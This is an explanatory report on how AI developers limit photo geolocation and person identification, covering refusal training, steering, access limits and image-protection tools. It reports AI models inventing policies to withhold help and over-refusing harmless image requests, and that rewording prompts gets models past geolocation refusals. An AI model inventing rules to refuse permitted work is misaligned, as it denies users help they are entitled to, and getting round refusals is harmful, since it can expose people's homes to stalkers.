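Anthropic publishes one test that bears on surveillance. It gives a model control of a computer in a closed environment and asks it to carry out 112 harmful tasks. Some involve surveillance and collecting people's data without permission, while others involve harmful content or abuse on a large scale. In the October 2026 summary, the models declined these shares:

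| Model | Tasks declined |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 87.5% |

These figures look much worse than the 98.5% for ChatGPT agent, but the tasks differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of which company's models protect privacy better. Anthropic also combines the three areas in one score, so a model could decline almost all of the surveillance tasks and do badly on the rest, or the reverse, and the score would not show it. The test measures the model without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, so people who try to misuse those products may succeed less often than the scores suggest.

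The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is more than 200 pages long, but none of its headings mentions identifying people or working out where a photo was taken. Its vision tests cover scientific figures, charts and university-level questions. Anthropic tells developers that Claude refuses to name people, so a score for how reliably it refuses would be useful to them.

Scores from different companies would be easier to compare if an outside group ran the same photos and requests through every model. Wang, Tang and colleagues did this for private text in their sticky-note test, using models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Outsiders can measure refusals and over-refusal this way, but they normally have no access to a version without refusal training, so the public depends on what developers choose to measure and publish about the underlying ability.

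## Training a model to refuse or to answer less precisely

Refusal training produces the refusals that outsiders can measure. The same kind of training can also teach a model to answer less precisely, for example by naming the country where a photo was taken but not the street.

### How developers train a refusal

Developers begin with a written policy. OpenAI decided that GPT-4V should decline to identify people in images, including by judging whether two pictures showed the same person. It was also supposed to decline questions about sensitive traits such as age or race, and requests for ungrounded inferences.

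Developers then collect requests that the policy covers and pair each with a preferred answer. OpenAI took its examples of ungrounded inference from red teaming, and people reviewed them before training. In one example, a user sends a photo of a person and asks what personality type that person has, and the preferred answer is a one-line apology.

Photos make this step harder, because a harmless sentence and a harmless picture can be harmful together. To get such examples for its rules on illicit advice, OpenAI adapted its existing harmful text requests. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful phrases in each request, and OpenAI replaced them with pictures from the web, such as a knife for "kill". People then removed the poor results.

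In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of training, the developer adjusts the network to minimise

L = −log P(preferred answer | image, request)

over all the examples, which makes the preferred answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person or another model. A common version of this training maximises

average score − β · D

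where D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how strongly the training discourages such movement. Reasoning models can also use the policy more directly. In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reports that the model can reason about safety policies before it responds to a risky request.

Finally, the developer tests the model. After training, GPT-4V declined 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and all requests for ungrounded inferences. OpenAI also checked the style of the refusals and counted only short ones as correct. The share in the correct style rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences.

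### Why the ability usually remains

Both formulas depend only on the model's answers. If the preferred answer to "who is this?" is an apology, the network can learn to give it without losing the link between the face and the name. In reinforcement learning, the second term also discourages wider changes. Refusal training therefore mainly changes a model's propensity and usually leaves its capability intact.

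In tests by Tömekçe and colleagues, GPT-4V gave correct answers it had previously withheld once the requests were reworded. This is good evidence that training had not removed the ability, because a change of wording would not have brought it back.

Unlearning aims to remove the ability itself. A developer might train a model until it can no longer name certain faces, while checking that it still does well on other tasks. To confirm that the skill is gone, the developer would have to test a version of the model that does not refuse, and check whether a little more training restores the skill. If it does, the knowledge was probably still in the network.

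Unlearning is probably easier for some visual skills than for others. The link between one face and one name is a fairly isolated fact, and a model could lose many such links and still read invoices. Geolocation draws on knowledge of plants, buildings, scripts and road markings, which the model also needs to describe a garden or translate a sign. Goh and colleagues looked for a unit in CLIP that represented San Francisco and found none, so there may be no single part to remove. These points suggest that geolocation would be hard to unlearn, but they do not show that unlearning fails.

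Developers can also try to keep a model from learning private facts. OpenAI filtered the training data for o1 to reduce personal information. Filtering has to be very thorough to prevent a model from learning faces, since Hintersdorf and colleagues found that a few captioned pictures of a person can be enough.

### Answers between yes and no

A flat refusal also turns away people with a good reason to ask. A model could instead describe a person without naming them, as OpenAI and Be My Eyes planned for blind users of Be My AI. A user could then learn that a grey-haired man in a green coat is smiling at them. But a useful description often includes a rough age, one of the traits that OpenAI treated as sensitive in its policy for GPT-4V. In 2023, OpenAI left open whether blind people should receive special consideration, and whether a model should name public figures such as Alan Turing.

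When asked where a photo was taken, a model can name the country instead of the street. That is enough for someone who wants to know whether an old holiday picture shows Spain or Portugal, but not for a stalker, who needs the street. Less precise answers give weaker protection in small places, because naming a village of 300 people reveals far more about where somebody lives than naming a city of five million. A limit based on an area's population would therefore protect villagers better than one based on words such as "city". Even then, someone could combine rough answers about many photos from one account to work out the owner's home town and the weeks when they are usually away.

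A model could also ask why the user wants to know. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models' behaviour, forbids asking about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. One problem with such questions is that users can easily lie. OpenAI makes a similar point in its rule against tailored political persuasion, where it says that anyone could get around an exception by posing as the person they want to manipulate. A model may still ask about purpose to find another way to help. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model declines to give a mayor's personal phone number but offers to suggest an official channel if the user explains why they want to get in touch.

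### Matching the precision to the picture

The idea of controlling how precisely a VLM reveals a location goes back to *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Mendes and colleagues collected 1,000 conversations about where images were taken and tested how well VLMs could moderate them. They concluded that VLMs seemed to need training on labelled examples to accurately moderate fine details, such as the name of a restaurant or building.

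A moderator of this kind still needs someone to decide how much detail is too much. In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (2026), Yang, Mendes and colleagues argue that the right level depends on what the picture shows. An exact answer can be justified for a famous landmark but usually not for a private home. Their benchmark, VLM-GeoPrivacy, has human labels for three levels of detail: nothing more precise than a continent or similar region, the country or city, and the exact place. They found that models often revealed too much in sensitive settings and that attackers could use prompts to make them reveal more. They also argue that a blanket ban on geolocation fails to separate legitimate uses from malicious ones.

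*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this benchmark to compare ways of correcting how precisely a model discloses a location. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

| Method | Right level | Too precise | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Privacy policy added to the prompt | 48.8% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
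| Same push towards vagueness for every photo | 50.0% | 34.7% | 15.3% |
| Push chosen for each photo | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |

Fine-tuning worked best here, but it more than doubled the share of answers that were too vague. The written policy hardly changed this model's answers. With Llama-3.2-11B, the policy reduced the share of answers that were too precise from 40.7% to 23.9% but doubled the share that were too vague, so the model chose the right level of precision less often than it did without the policy.

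The fourth method, which Chen and colleagues developed, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Just before the model starts its answer, a program reads its hidden state h, the vector of numbers inside one layer at the last word of the request. It then calculates

u = (h − h̄) · a

where h̄ is the average hidden state and a is a direction that runs from photos whose exact place the model may name towards photos that call for no location. Two thresholds divide the values of u into the three levels. If u is high, the program adds a vector to the hidden state at each word of the answer, which makes the answer vaguer. If u is low, it adds a different vector for more detail, and in the middle range it does nothing.

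This works because the hidden state already holds information about how private a scene is. For Qwen3.5-4B, a linear formula based on the hidden state picked the right level for 57.6% of the photos, compared with 47.3% for the model's own answers. For the older InstructBLIP, the figures were 54.3% and 28.0%. The comparison favours the formula, because the researchers fitted it to examples with known levels and did not train the unmodified models on them. Still, the models evidently distinguish private scenes from public ones better than their answers suggest.

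The scores measure how detailed an answer is, whether or not the location is correct. Some of the "too vague" answers may therefore reflect a failure to recognise the place rather than caution. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, which adds some error. The largest of the four models had only 11 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to leading models in late 2026.

### The cost of declining too much

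A model trained to decline harmful requests may also start declining harmless ones that look similar. In December 2024, OpenAI published scores for this on general tests of disallowed content. "Safe" is the share of responses without unsafe content, and "helpful" is the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Test | GPT-4o safe | GPT-4o helpful | o1 safe | o1 helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
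| Text only | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Text and image | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

GPT-4o wrongly declined 9% of the harmless requests in a text-only test and 52% of those in a test with images. The two tests used different requests, so the images may not account for the whole gap. One likely reason for part of the gap is that the model learned to treat certain kinds of pictures as a warning sign regardless of the question.

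The newer o1 almost eliminated this problem, but it gave unsafe responses at four times the rate. If the test rates applied to 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, GPT-4o would decline 5,148 harmless requests and give one unsafe response, while o1 would decline 396 and give four. Most people would probably prefer o1 for questions about recipes and homework, but the choice would be much harder if each unsafe response gave a stalker an address.

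These rates don't apply to everyday use, because test designers deliberately choose harmless requests that touch on safety topics. The tests also cover many subjects, so the rates don't show how often either model wrongly declined a question about a person or place. Both models are now old, and the rates mainly show how much two models from the same company can differ.

Models sometimes also decline because of rules that don't exist. OpenAI had a monitor check about 102,000 responses for deception, and in 91 of them the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, the model declined to write a study plan for a user's application to a university in China because it reasoned that this would be cheating. An invented rule about photos could block harmless requests in the same way, and the user would have no way to know that the rule wasn't real.

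OpenAI has also changed how it wants its models to refuse since GPT-4V. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to "safe completion" in September 2025. In one example in the October version, a user asks for the home addresses, phone numbers and other details of a company's employees. OpenAI classes a reply that only apologizes as a violation of the rules. The model should withhold the private details but also suggest another way to propose a business partnership.

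### The rules in force

The Model Spec forbids OpenAI's models from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is online. Neither users nor the companies that build on the models can override this rule. What counts as private depends partly on context. For example, a model may give a public official's office phone number but not their personal number.

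The privacy section does not mention faces or photos, so a model has to infer whether the location of a house in a picture is private information. The examples suggest that it often is, since they treat home addresses as private. They give less guidance on whether the model may name a public figure from a photo.

A separate rule allows a model to transform private material that the user has supplied. In OpenAI's example, the user uploads a directory of former students and gets back a table of names and phone numbers. The same reasoning probably allows a model to read out a letter visible in a user's photo, because the user already has the text. This exception would not cover working out where the photo was taken or recalling a stranger's name, since both add information that the user did not supply. Under the exception, a user can also have a model transcribe somebody else's letter, because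 OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have the right to provide what they upload.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of these updates list no new privacy rule, so the October 2025 rule probably still applies, although both updates also included small edits that the summaries omit. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October version that its models did not yet fully follow it.

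Anthropic's rule against naming people in images is simpler, and its developer guide makes no exception for public figures. The guide lists the rule as a limitation, alongside Claude's difficulty with counting objects, but refers readers to the usage policy. This reference suggests that the limitation is a deliberate rule and not just an inability. The guide has no similar rule about working out where a photo was taken.

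A flat rule like this is easier to test than one that depends on context, because any name counts as a failure. But it also blocks harmless requests, such as a student's question about a portrait in a history book. Other developers have been more permissive. Among models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan in a street photo, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined.

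### The same request from different people

A model usually has little information about the person who sent a request. Suppose 1,000 people each upload a picture of an ordinary house and ask where it is, and one of them is a stalker. If the model refuses 90% of such requests, about 899 harmless users get no answer, and the stalker still has a one in ten chance of getting an answer. Further training can change the refusal rate, but it cannot make the rate higher for the stalker than for everyone else if their requests look the same.

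The Model Spec tells a model to decline when a user reveals an illegal purpose, even if it would give the same information to somebody else. This catches careless users and those who make open threats, but a stalker can leave out the reason. OpenAI acknowledges that a model often lacks the context to detect misuse of uploaded material, and relies partly on measures outside the model, such as monitoring.

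Matching precision to the picture doesn't solve this either. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the right level of precision depends on the scene, not on how the user words the request. A woman who wants to know which of her old flats appears in an unlabelled photo would get the same vague answer as a stranger asking about the same photo. Under contextual integrity, the two cases differ because it also matters who receives the information. A vague answer is still a better compromise than a flat refusal, because knowing the country may be enough to remind the woman which flat it was but is of little use to the stranger.

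Rules about faces have another gap, because other clues in a photo can reveal a name. In a small pilot test in 2026, Claude declined to recognise faces but could still work out names from these clues. A developer could close this gap by forbidding the model to name anyone in a photo, whatever the clue. But the model would then have to refuse to read out the name on a conference badge, even for a blind user who wants to know who has just said hello.

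## Limiting inputs, tools and access

Restrictions don't depend on the model's own judgement, so they can still work when a user talks the model out of refusing. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused many requests to identify where a photo was taken, but with the right wording both models answered every time. A service can set limits at each stage of a request, starting with who may send it.

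### Selecting users

GeoSpy, a commercial tool that locates photos, began as a side project by Daniel Heinen and his twin brothers. For a time, anyone could use a free version (Silverman, 2025, *AI-enabled geolocation*). 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reports that some members of the public asked for help with stalking specific women. Heinen pushed back, but his company, Graylark Technologies, closed public access only after 404 Media contacted him. In January 2025, the company's website offered the paid version to police, government agencies, investigators, journalists and companies, according to The Star's *This AI tool claims to be able to geolocate any photo* (2025).

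404 Media's *Cops Are Buying 'GeoSpy', an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* revealed GeoSpy's first confirmed police customers, the Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office. Graylark has since renamed the tool Raven, and only government and enterprise customers may use it. In October 2026, *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026) reported that Raven could now identify for police the home shown in an indoor photo. TechRadar's *This AI tool can now turn ordinary household photos into location clues* (Cawley, 2026) is almost certainly also about Raven, since TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) had described Raven in nearly the same words eleven days earlier.

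Raven uses distinctive details in a room to look for other photos of the same property, even if they show it differently. In one demonstration, a picture of a washing machine and dryer was enough. The results matched listings on Airbnb, Vrbo and Zillow, so the tool probably finds only homes whose pictures it already has. According to Bot Mutiny's *Raven (GeoSpy) Pitches Police on Interior Photo Geolocation* (2026), Heinen has said of the indoor skill, "we didn't train it to do that". Even a tool built for geolocation can therefore gain an unplanned skill. The demonstrations show only successes, and the Miami-Dade office said its limited use of the tool had led to no major breakthroughs or arrests.

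Closing GeoSpy to the public shut out the people who had asked for help with stalking, but also anyone who wanted to find their grandparents' old house. The remaining users could still misuse it. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* reports that Heinen shared a video about using the tool on undocumented immigrants in Los Angeles. TechSpot notes that dozens of police officers face accusations of using licence-plate readers to stalk women. A log that ties each search to a case would make such abuse easier to find.

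Limiting access is harder for general chatbots, because they serve the public. An identity check can establish who somebody is, but not why they want to know where a house is. It may still deter some people, since they can no longer act anonymously.

### Removing detail from the image

A service can also change the picture before the model receives it. If it blurs the faces, no prompt will get the model to recognise them. But the model also can't describe those faces to people who need a description, as happened when Be My AI obscured faces for its blind testers. Blurring faces also leaves name badges and surroundings visible, and does not hide the location.

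Lowering a photo's resolution can hide small background text while keeping documents readable. In a photo scaled to 1,000 pixels wide, the characters on the number plate from the earlier example would be about 3 pixels tall, at the limit of legibility. On an A4 invoice that fills the width of the photo, capital letters in 10-point type would still be about 12 pixels tall, so the service could continue to serve customers who send in invoices. But a user can get around the limit by cropping the photo before uploading it.

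Models can still geolocate some photos after moderate shrinking. Wang and colleagues scaled photos of Californian homes down to 1,080 pixels and compressed them. GPT-5 placed 20% of them within 1 km of the true location both before and after, and Claude Opus 4.5 placed 23%. The share placed within 25 km fell from 57% to 47% for GPT-5 and from 50% to 47% for Claude. The test was small and may have used only 30 photos. Wang and colleagues describe a set of 150, but every percentage is a multiple of one thirtieth. Still, plants, buildings and hills evidently remain recognisable at a size that makes small text hard to read.

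### Switching off tools

Without web search, a model loses the captions and other facts it could have found online, and without cropping it loses small details. Neither limit affects what the model learned in training. A ban on cropping would have made little difference for Willison's photo, because o3 had placed it on the Central Coast before it first cropped the image.

Switching tools off for every image would make the product much worse, for example for users who want the opening hours of a café in a picture. A service could switch them off only for pictures of homes or private people, but it would first need to recognise such pictures reliably, which is difficult because a holiday flat and a stranger's home can look the same.

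When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it blocked certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity. It also switched off the agent's memory so that a malicious web page could not trick the agent into revealing stored information, and limited the network access of its command-line tool mainly to downloading images and certain datasets. These measures mostly protect the user rather than the people in the user's photos.

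Raven depends on another input, its collection of property photos. Bot Mutiny recounts that Airbnb told 404 Media it removes location metadata from listing photos, lets hosts show only an approximate location and gives out the address only after a booking. Both Airbnb and Zillow forbid automated copying of their data. If they could enforce this, Raven would probably lose much of its skill with indoor photos. A general VLM would lose far less, because it relies on broad knowledge rather than on matching a photo to a particular room.

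### Watch mode

ChatGPT agent also has a "watch mode", which starts when the agent opens a sensitive page in its visual browser, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stays on for the rest of the task. In this mode, the agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This is meant to ensure that someone can step in if the agent makes a mistake or follows instructions hidden in a web page.

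This makes the agent less convenient, since nobody can leave it to sort an inbox overnight. Activity is also a weak sign of attention, because a user can keep the conversation open without reading it. OpenAI therefore combines watch mode with requests for confirmation. In its tests, the agent asked before relevant actions such as purchases and emails in 91% of cases, and OpenAI believes flaws in the test made this figure lower than the true rate. The agent always asked before financial transactions in these tests.

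OpenAI also lists watch mode as a defence against users who give the agent harmful tasks, but it probably does little to stop them. For example, a man who has got into his ex-wife's email account would be willing to watch while the agent searches it. Watch mode also doesn't protect other people whose messages appear on the screen.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate model that sorts requests or answers into allowed and forbidden ones. It can block an answer that the main model would otherwise give. Developers can also change it faster than they can retrain the main model. OpenAI says it can quickly update the monitors and filters that protect ChatGPT agent from malicious web pages.

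Rare misuse makes false alarms a serious problem. If a share p of requests is harmful, and the classifier flags a share t of the harmful requests and a share f of the harmless ones, then the share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

p · t / (p · t + (1 − p) · f)

Suppose one photo request in 1,000 comes from somebody looking for a stranger's home. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 20,930 out of a million requests, and only 950 of those would be harmful. The service can hardly ban everybody it flags, but it could give them a less precise answer.

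Answers are easier to judge than intentions, since an exact address is easy to recognise. But a filter that looks only for addresses and coordinates will miss descriptions of visual clues, which may be enough for somebody who knows the area to identify the location. Wang and colleagues found that more than 94% of the refusals by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still described such clues in detail.

### Rate limits, monitoring and bans

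A rate limit caps how many images an account can send in a given time, which mainly affects people who search in bulk. With a limit of 20 photos a day, the burglar with a thousand holiday photos would need 50 days and get about one usable location a day. The limit would hardly affect most people. The blind testers of Be My AI asked for fewer than two descriptions a day on average in 2023, although some will have needed many more on certain days.

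A rate limit would not affect a stalker with a single photo, and a burglar can get around it by opening several accounts. OpenAI's policies forbid this, but they are unlikely to deter a burglar.

Monitoring can link requests that look harmless individually, such as forty questions about pictures of the same woman. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI uses both automated and human review. But a ban usually comes after the model has answered, and one answer can be enough to give a stalker someone's address. Monitoring also creates a privacy risk, because reviewers may see photos of people who did nothing wrong.

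### Withholding a model

A developer can also decide not to release a model. PIGEON, a geolocation system from Stanford University, began as a class project by three friends, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta et al., 2023) describes two models built on CLIP. The first, also called PIGEON, was trained on 400,000 Street View images. It placed 40.4% of test locations within 25 km of their true position and won all six games against one of the world's best GeoGuessr players. The second, PIGEOTTO, was trained on more than 4 million Flickr and Wikipedia photos and works on ordinary pictures.

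The team published its code but withheld the weights (the model's parameters) because of the risk of misuse. The code cannot locate anything without them. The project's website, *PIGEON* (2024), still stated this policy in January 2026. The team also withholds its dataset, but gives institutions access case by case if it considers the purpose beneficial. It has helped INTERPOL, the international police organisation, with a criminal investigation.

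When a developer withholds a model from the public, people cannot get around the restriction by rewording their prompts. However, other researchers cannot easily check the model for bias or test defences against it. Withholding the model also works only until somebody else releases one that is as good. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union predicted in 2023 that similar technology would almost certainly become widely available.

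The prediction has largely come true. PIGEOTTO placed 36.7% of the photos in the standard Im2GPS3k test set within 25 km of their true locations. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 36.4% on the same set for Qwen3-VL-30B, a general model that anyone can download. Qwen was less accurate at the country level, with 67.0% within 750 km compared with PIGEOTTO's 72.4%, and it may have seen some of these old public photos in training. Even so, withholding PIGEOTTO's weights now does little to keep this level of skill from the public.

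### How well open-weight models locate photos

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. When people run a copy on their own computers, the developer cannot verify who they are, limit how many photos they process, ban them or recall the copy. Restrictions that OpenAI or Google place on their own models do not apply to open-weight models, so they protect a photo only to the extent that open-weight models are worse at working out where it was taken.

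The table compares results published in 2026. The tests differ too much for comparisons between rows.

| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Im2GPS3k photos, within 25 km | Qwen3-VL-30B: 36.4% | GPT-5.2: 37.8% |
| Photos without famous landmarks, right city | GeoVista: 35.2% | GPT-5.4: 39.5%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 51.3% |
| Photo plus a hint about the area, within 1 km | Better of two Qwen3-VL models: 32.6% | Claude Opus 5: 52.6% |
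| Street-level accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 1.9% | Gemini 3 Flash: 5.4% |

The second row, from *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows GeoVista, a small model with 7 billion parameters that its developers trained to locate photos with tools such as web search. The other rows show general models. In the third row, from *GeoContext* (2026), the models received a reference point up to 6 km from the true location, which made the task much easier. The versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters were only 2 points apart, and both scored higher than the closed model Claude Haiku 4.5, at 25.0%. The last row, from *ERGeoBench* (2026), has low scores for every model.

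Open-weight models thus come close to some leading closed models at finding the city but are further behind at finding the exact place. *Learning to Wander* (2026) also concludes that closed models are best but that the gap is narrowing, and it describes the open GLM-4.5V as especially strong. Wang and colleagues did not test open models because they believed such models could not locate users' photos precisely, but the two studies they cite are from 2025.

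People can also train an open model further. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that named the right city for 55.8% of its test photos and beat every open and closed model in the comparison. The model's developers also made the test set, which probably helped its results. *GeoMetric* (2026) presents a method that builds on another open model of that size and ranked first on 15 of 20 scores across four older test sets.

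A free model can probably name the right city for about a third of ordinary photos. The best open-weight models of December 2026 may well do better, since most of the models in the table are older.

### Protecting a photo before posting it

People can also change a photo before they share it, which does not depend on any developer's cooperation. GeoShield, from 2025, makes small changes to the pixels. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, look for a change δ to an image I that will

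maximise d(f(I + δ), G), with no colour value changing by more than ε

Here f(I + δ) is the location the model predicts from the changed image, G is the true location and d is the distance between them. Outsiders can't solve this directly for a closed model because they can't see its internals. GeoShield therefore computes the change using freely available encoders such as CLIP, since the same change may also mislead other models. It has a VLM describe the photo without geographic clues, then subtracts the description's vector from the image's vector. It treats the remainder as the geographic part and tries to suppress it, both in the whole image and in regions with objects that could reveal the location, such as a tower.

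Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise in steps, to reconstruct the photo. At each step, the program slightly adjusts the image to increase its similarity to a false location, as measured by GeoCLIP, a model that matches photos with GPS coordinates. Other terms in the calculation keep edges and smooth surfaces close to the original.

GeoCloak, from October 2026, changes the clues in a photo that reveal where it was taken. One AI agent lists the clues and guesses the location. A second agent edits them, starting with those that reveal a lot but take up little space, such as a street sign in the background. It may erase the sign, replace its text or add a misleading object, and it can add small pixel changes for clues too large to edit. The cycle repeats until the first agent can no longer name the right country, for at most 20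 rounds. The program undoes any edit that changes the main subject or makes the picture too different from the original.

Both 2026 teams compared their method with GeoShield.

| Test | Unprotected | GeoShield | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right city, average of 11 ways of locating photos | 41.2% | 19.7% | 9.9% (GeoCloak) |
| Right city, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.3% | 33.2% | 13.8% (GeoCloak) |
| Within 1 km, GPT-5 | 19.1% | 10.0% | 2.3% (diffusion) |
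| Within 1 km, Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 17.1% | 2.3% (diffusion) |
| Within 25 km, GPT-5 | 59.3% | 48.2% | 33.2% (diffusion) |

The diffusion method hides the street much better than the city. On these photos of people at or near their homes in California, it cut the share located to within 1 km to below 5% for all five commercial models, but GPT-5 still came within 200 km for 74% of the photos. This helps against a stalker looking for an address but does little against an advertiser who needs only the general area. GeoCloak's results exclude photos dominated by a famous landmark, on the assumption that their owners want people to know where they were.

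Protection works fairly well even against models that weren't used to create it. The diffusion method used only GeoCLIP and none of the five commercial models. GeoCloak planned its edits with Gemini 2.5 Pro and cut that model's accuracy by 80% and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 73%. The accuracy of GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation tool, fell from 30.7% to 5.7%.

Image quality has also improved. Two people who compared protected photos with the originals gave GeoCloak 4.43 out of 5 for overall quality and GeoShield 2.53. In the other team's study, three evaluators gave the diffusion method more than 4.85 for naturalness. Each team ran the study of its own method, so the scores do not show whether GeoCloak or the diffusion method looks better. Natural-looking changes can also make a photo inaccurate. A false street sign does no harm in a holiday picture, but it could mislead people if the picture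 were later used as evidence of an accident.

Attackers can undo some of the protection. When Wu and colleagues told models to disregard clues that might be fake, the models named the right city for 15.9% of the GeoCloak photos instead of 11.1%. In another very small test, software that removes pixel changes from images reduced GPT-5's average error on the diffusion-protected photos from 194 km to 50 km.

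The newer methods are slow. The diffusion method needs about two minutes per photo on a powerful graphics card, and GeoCloak typically takes eight minutes and costs 32 cents. GeoCloak also needs the true location, so users of the standard version give both the photo and the location to the company whose models do the editing. A version built on open models avoids this and is only slightly weaker. On one set of photos, it cut city-level accuracy from 24.1% to 7.4%, while the standard version cut it to 4.0%.

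The protection also works against open-weight models. GeoCloak reduced GeoVista's accuracy from 35.2% to 11.1% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 24.5% to 6.4%. Further training Qwen3.5-9B on protected photos with known locations raised its accuracy only to 11.3%. But a protected photo does not change as models improve, and its owner cannot protect the pictures that friends have already posted.

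## Choosing between refusal training and restriction

Neither refusal training nor restriction is better for every skill, and the choice between them depends on a few questions about the skill itself.

One factor is how severe the harm is and whether it can be undone. A person can change a leaked password in a minute, but a woman whose stalker has found her address may have to move, and people can't easily change their faces. When the harm is worse, a developer can justify refusing a larger number of harmless requests to prevent it.

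Refusal training also works better when harmful requests look different from harmless ones, because the model can learn to tell them apart. When they look the same, refusals affect both groups equally, so the developer has to either use information the model lacks, such as how many photos an account has sent, or make the answers less precise for everybody.

A skill is hard to remove without damaging useful skills that draw on the same knowledge. Developers should also consider who would lose the skill and how easily those people could replace it. A tourist can ask at the hotel which beach is in a picture, but a blind person alone at home may have nobody to read them a letter.

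Finally, limiting a skill prevents less harm if other services already offer it. Google's chatbot Bard refused to discuss pictures of people in 2023, but Google's visual search tool, Lens, correctly identified OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred people in uploaded pictures for privacy, then suggested other services that might find them. A limit can still stop people who won't make the effort to use another service.

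### Why the four skills need different limits

The table applies these questions to four skills. The last row is a judgement, and a developer who weighs the harms differently could reasonably disagree with it.

| | Geolocation | Background text | Person identification | Screen reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely harm | A stalker finds a home | A stranger learns an address or illness | A stranger learns a name, then an address | A company receives other people's messages |
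| Do harmful requests look different? | Rarely | Rarely | Requests for a name do, but their purpose is unclear | No, the user may not ask for the private text at all |
| Separable from useful skills? | Hardly | No | Partly | No |
| Who loses without it? | Journalists, families with old photos | Blind people, businesses | Blind people, students of history | People who use agents |
| Available elsewhere? | Yes, but less precisely in free models | Yes | Yes, from face-search engines | Yes |
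| Sensible first measure | Vaguer answers about homes, limits on bulk use | Keep it, but train the model not to volunteer private details | Train the model not to name private people, and withhold face search | Limit what the agent captures and how long companies keep it |

For geolocation, training can make the model give less precise locations for homes than for landmarks. This training does little to stop bulk searches that need only the right city, so the service also needs to limit the number of searches.

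A model that refuses to read background text usually does little to protect privacy, because the user already has the picture and can often read the text without help. Refusal protects more when the text is too small or faint for most people to read. It is still sensible to train the model to describe a kitchen without mentioning the name on a medicine bottle, unless the user asks.

Person identification is easier to limit by training because a request for a name is usually easy to recognise. But refusals are not enough if the model can use a face-search engine. Withholding that tool removes most of the additional risk and leaves the model's other skills intact.

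When an agent reads a user's screen, it can expose private information before the model answers, because the screenshot may already contain a message from the user's friend. The user has asked for nothing improper, so the model has no request to refuse. Capturing only the relevant window and deleting old screenshots would protect the friend better than refusal training.

### Weighing harmless refusals against severe harm

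Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests to locate a photo, of which 0.1% are harmful. It adopts a rule that blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The rates are invented, but they show the scale of the problem:

- Harmful requests stopped: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Harmless requests refused: 999,000 × 0.10 = 99,900
- Harmless refusals for each harmful request stopped: 99,900 / 950 ≈ 105

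Let H be the average damage that a harmful request would do, and C the average cost of refusing a harmless one. The rule does more good than harm if

950 · H > 99,900 · C, so H > 105 · C

If a needless refusal causes a dollar's worth of lost time and annoyance, the rule is worthwhile when the average harmful request would do more than about $105 of damage. Moving house because of a stalker costs far more than that, even without counting the fear.

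However, many harmful requests would come to nothing. Suppose the model would find the exact place in one case in five, half of the people it refuses would not find another tool, and one in twenty of the remaining cases would lead to serious harm. The rule then prevents

950 × 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/20 ≈ 4.75

serious harms, at a cost of about 21,000 harmless refusals each. Most people would probably still accept $21,000 worth of annoyance to prevent a violent attack, but perhaps not to prevent a burglary.

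The developer can improve this balance more by reducing the burden of refusals on harmless users than by catching the last few harmful requests. If the rule caught all 1,000 harmful requests, the number of harmless refusals per serious harm prevented would fall only from about 21,000 to 20,000. Suppose instead that the model names the country rather than refusing, and that this satisfies four in five harmless users without helping the stalkers. Only 19,980 harmless users would then go without a useful answer, or about 4,200 per serious harm prevented.

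The same rule would be much harder to justify for reading text, where harmful requests are probably rarer. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, the service would refuse about 10,500 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped.

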